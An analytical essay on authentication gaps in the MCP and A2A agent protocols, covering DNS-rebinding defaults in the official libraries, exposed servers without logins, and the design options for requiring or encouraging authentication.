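By March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) required servers to validate the Origin header to stop DNS rebinding, in which a web page reaches a local server under the attacker's domain name. On December 2, 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) recorded that the official Python library did not enable protection against this attack by default, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) recorded the same fault in the TypeScript library. For eight months, a developer who kept a library's defaults could end up with a server that broke one of the protocol's few absolute rules.

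| Official library | Protection on by default from | For which servers |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Version 1.23.0 | Those on localhost created with FastMCP(), the library's simpler interface |
| TypeScript | Version 1.24.0 | Those on localhost created with createMcpExpressApp() |
| Go | Version 1.4.0 | Those that receive a request over loopback, even if they listen on all interfaces |

Developers who assemble a Python or TypeScript server from lower-level parts still have to turn the protection on. *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies the TypeScript fault as an insecure default with a severity score of 7.6. The fault affected only HTTP servers that ran on localhost without authentication. The Go library kept the same default for longer, and OSV's entry on it, *CVE-2026-34742*, dates from April 2026.

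These changes protect a developer's laptop from web pages, but they do much less for a server on the internet. The Model Context Protocol's *Serve with Express*, a guide to the beta of the TypeScript library's second version, explains that binding to all interfaces drops the default check unless the developer lists the host names the server uses. Even with that list, a stranger can send a request with the right name in it. The developer has to add a separate function to check tokens. The guide's first example, a server that saves notes, has no login.

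### How A2A handles the same points

The A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol lets independent agents pass tasks to one another. Its standard connections include no equivalent of stdio, so the designers had to deal with network callers from the start. Each agent publishes a file called an "agent card" at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's skills, its addresses and the login methods it accepts.

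The A2A Protocol probably allows an agent to accept unauthenticated requests if its card declares no authentication requirements. Its rule that a server "MUST authenticate every incoming request" looks much stricter than MCP's, but it also refers to the server's "declared authentication requirements". A customer or an auditor can see on the card that an A2A agent is open, whereas they have to send an MCP server a request to find out.

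| | MCP, July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Login over the network | SHOULD authenticate; authorization is OPTIONAL | MUST authenticate, according to what the card declares |
| How a client gets a credential | The OAuth sequence above | Left to each organisation |
| Limits on each caller | Permissions attached to the token, if the server supports authorization | MUST check every operation against the caller's rights |
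| Origin header | MUST validate | No rule in the security chapter |
| Loopback binding | SHOULD, when running locally | No rule in the security chapter |

A2A's lack of rules on loopback and Origin makes sense for agents that companies run on public servers. But it leaves a gap for anyone who tests an A2A agent on a laptop, where a web page could reach the agent as easily as it could reach an MCP server.

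Because A2A relies on the card, a forged card could send a client to the wrong address. Agents may sign their cards, and clients should check the signature. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

### The case for compulsory authentication over HTTP

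The proposal would replace MCP's SHOULD with a MUST, so that an HTTP server without a login would no longer conform. Its first premise is that people other than the owner can reach HTTP servers, which is hard to dispute because proxies, published ports and browsers have often let outsiders in.

It also assumes that the servers have something worth protecting. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 640 servers offered 687 tools for running system commands without a credential. In a random sample of open servers, Zhou and colleagues found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. A demonstration with a command tool still gives a stranger control of the machine it runs on, but the number of open servers overstates the number of serious leaks.

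Developers often leave out the login when it is optional. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers through search engines for internet-connected devices, and about 40% of them required no login.

The most doubtful premise is that stricter wording would change what developers do. Although the protocol made the Origin check a MUST, the official libraries lacked it for eight months. The requirement did give researchers a clear rule to cite, and after they reported the violation, the Python and TypeScript libraries turned the protection on by default for some set-ups. A missing login is harder to report as a flaw while the protocol allows it. Alibaba dismissed the report about its open database server as "not applicable", which would have been harder if the server had broken the protocol's rules.

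The remaining question is what the rule would cost, and the objections are about that.

Some servers are meant to be public. A server that searches a library's documentation or provides weather forecasts holds no private data, and a login would only deter users. Exempting such servers from authentication is reasonable, but being read-only is not enough to justify an exemption. StarTree's server for Apache Pinot accepted only queries that began with "SELECT", yet anyone who could reach it could read every table.

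Hobbyists might respond to a compulsory login by choosing the shortest token that works. *Exposed by Design* found that servers with fixed tokens frequently had predictable or empty ones, which protect about as well as no token. Merely requiring a token would therefore make some open servers look protected without securing them, so the software would have to generate the token itself.

Running an identity provider is a burden for a small project. The Model Context Protocol's announcement of its July revision (2026) acknowledges that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. A company can use the login system it already has, but someone running a server for their house lights has none. This is a strong objection to requiring OAuth but a weak one to requiring authentication, because a long random token needs no identity provider. OAuth is worth the trouble when a server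 acts on many people's accounts.

A forced login would usually be better than none, even if it had flaws, as all 119 OAuth servers did. Many of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues consider require luring a particular user to a crafted link, whereas anyone who finds an open server by scanning can connect to it.

Ending open HTTP access would break old clients that can't log in. That matters less than it did, because the July revision already removed the opening exchange of messages that earlier clients relied on. The project also now promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so it could deprecate open HTTP access first and give developers that time to update their clients.

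The objections justify exempting intentionally public servers and offering a choice of login methods, but not letting a developer expose a server to the internet by omission.

### Designs short of a compulsory login

Four less drastic measures could apply with or without a stricter rule.

The library could require developers to explicitly declare a server public before it accepts callers without a credential. The server could announce this declaration to clients through "server/discover", a request that every server has had to support since July. Anyone could then see that the owner meant the server to be open, as they can on an A2A card.

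Alternatively, the library could generate a random token when an HTTP server first starts, as OpenClaw and Jupyter do, and the user would paste it into the client's settings. A conformance test could send a server requests it should refuse and report any it accepts. The A2A project runs such a test kit against its own libraries. A registry could also contact each remote server before listing it and reject any that offer their tools without a login. The official MCP registry checks only that publishers control the name they use.

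Two cases show how differently these measures work. In CVE-2025-61510, which Zhou and colleagues discovered, a company mistakenly left the login out of an internal MCP server connected to its customer database. Anyone who could connect could query over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The other case is CVE-2025-66414, the missing rebinding protection in the TypeScript library.

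| Measure | Customer database (CVE-2025-61510) | TypeScript library (CVE-2025-66414) |
|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | Probably prevented, since nobody meant the server to be public | Uncertain; a developer might declare a local server public to avoid the login |
| Generated token | Prevented, unless someone published the token | Prevented, because the malicious page would not have the token |
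| Conformance test | Not prevented under the current rules, because an open server passes | Would have caught it before release, if the project had tested the default set-up |
| Registry that refuses open servers | Not prevented, because an internal server has no reason to be listed | Not prevented, because the registry can't contact a server on someone's laptop |

The registry offers the least protection because both servers can be found without a listing. The researchers located the customer database through search engines, and a malicious page can find a server on the visitor's own machine by trying likely ports. Refusing to list open servers would still help agents and operators who choose servers from the registry, but mostly by excluding careless publishers.

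Conformance tests take little effort and could have found the library fault months earlier, since the rule already existed. However, they can only check what the rules require. If authentication became a MUST, the same test suite could send a request without a token and fail any server that accepted it, except those declared public.

A generated token is the only measure that would have prevented both cases, and it needs no change to the specification. However, users have to copy the token into each client, a step that stdio avoids. A shared token also works poorly for a team, so access to a customer database should eventually move to OAuth.

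The official libraries could combine the token with the public declaration. An HTTP server would start with a generated token, which a developer could replace with OAuth. Opening the server to everyone would require one clearly named setting, so documentation servers could stay public with one line of code. If a developer forgot about authentication altogether, as the company with the customer database did, the server would still reject unauthenticated requests.
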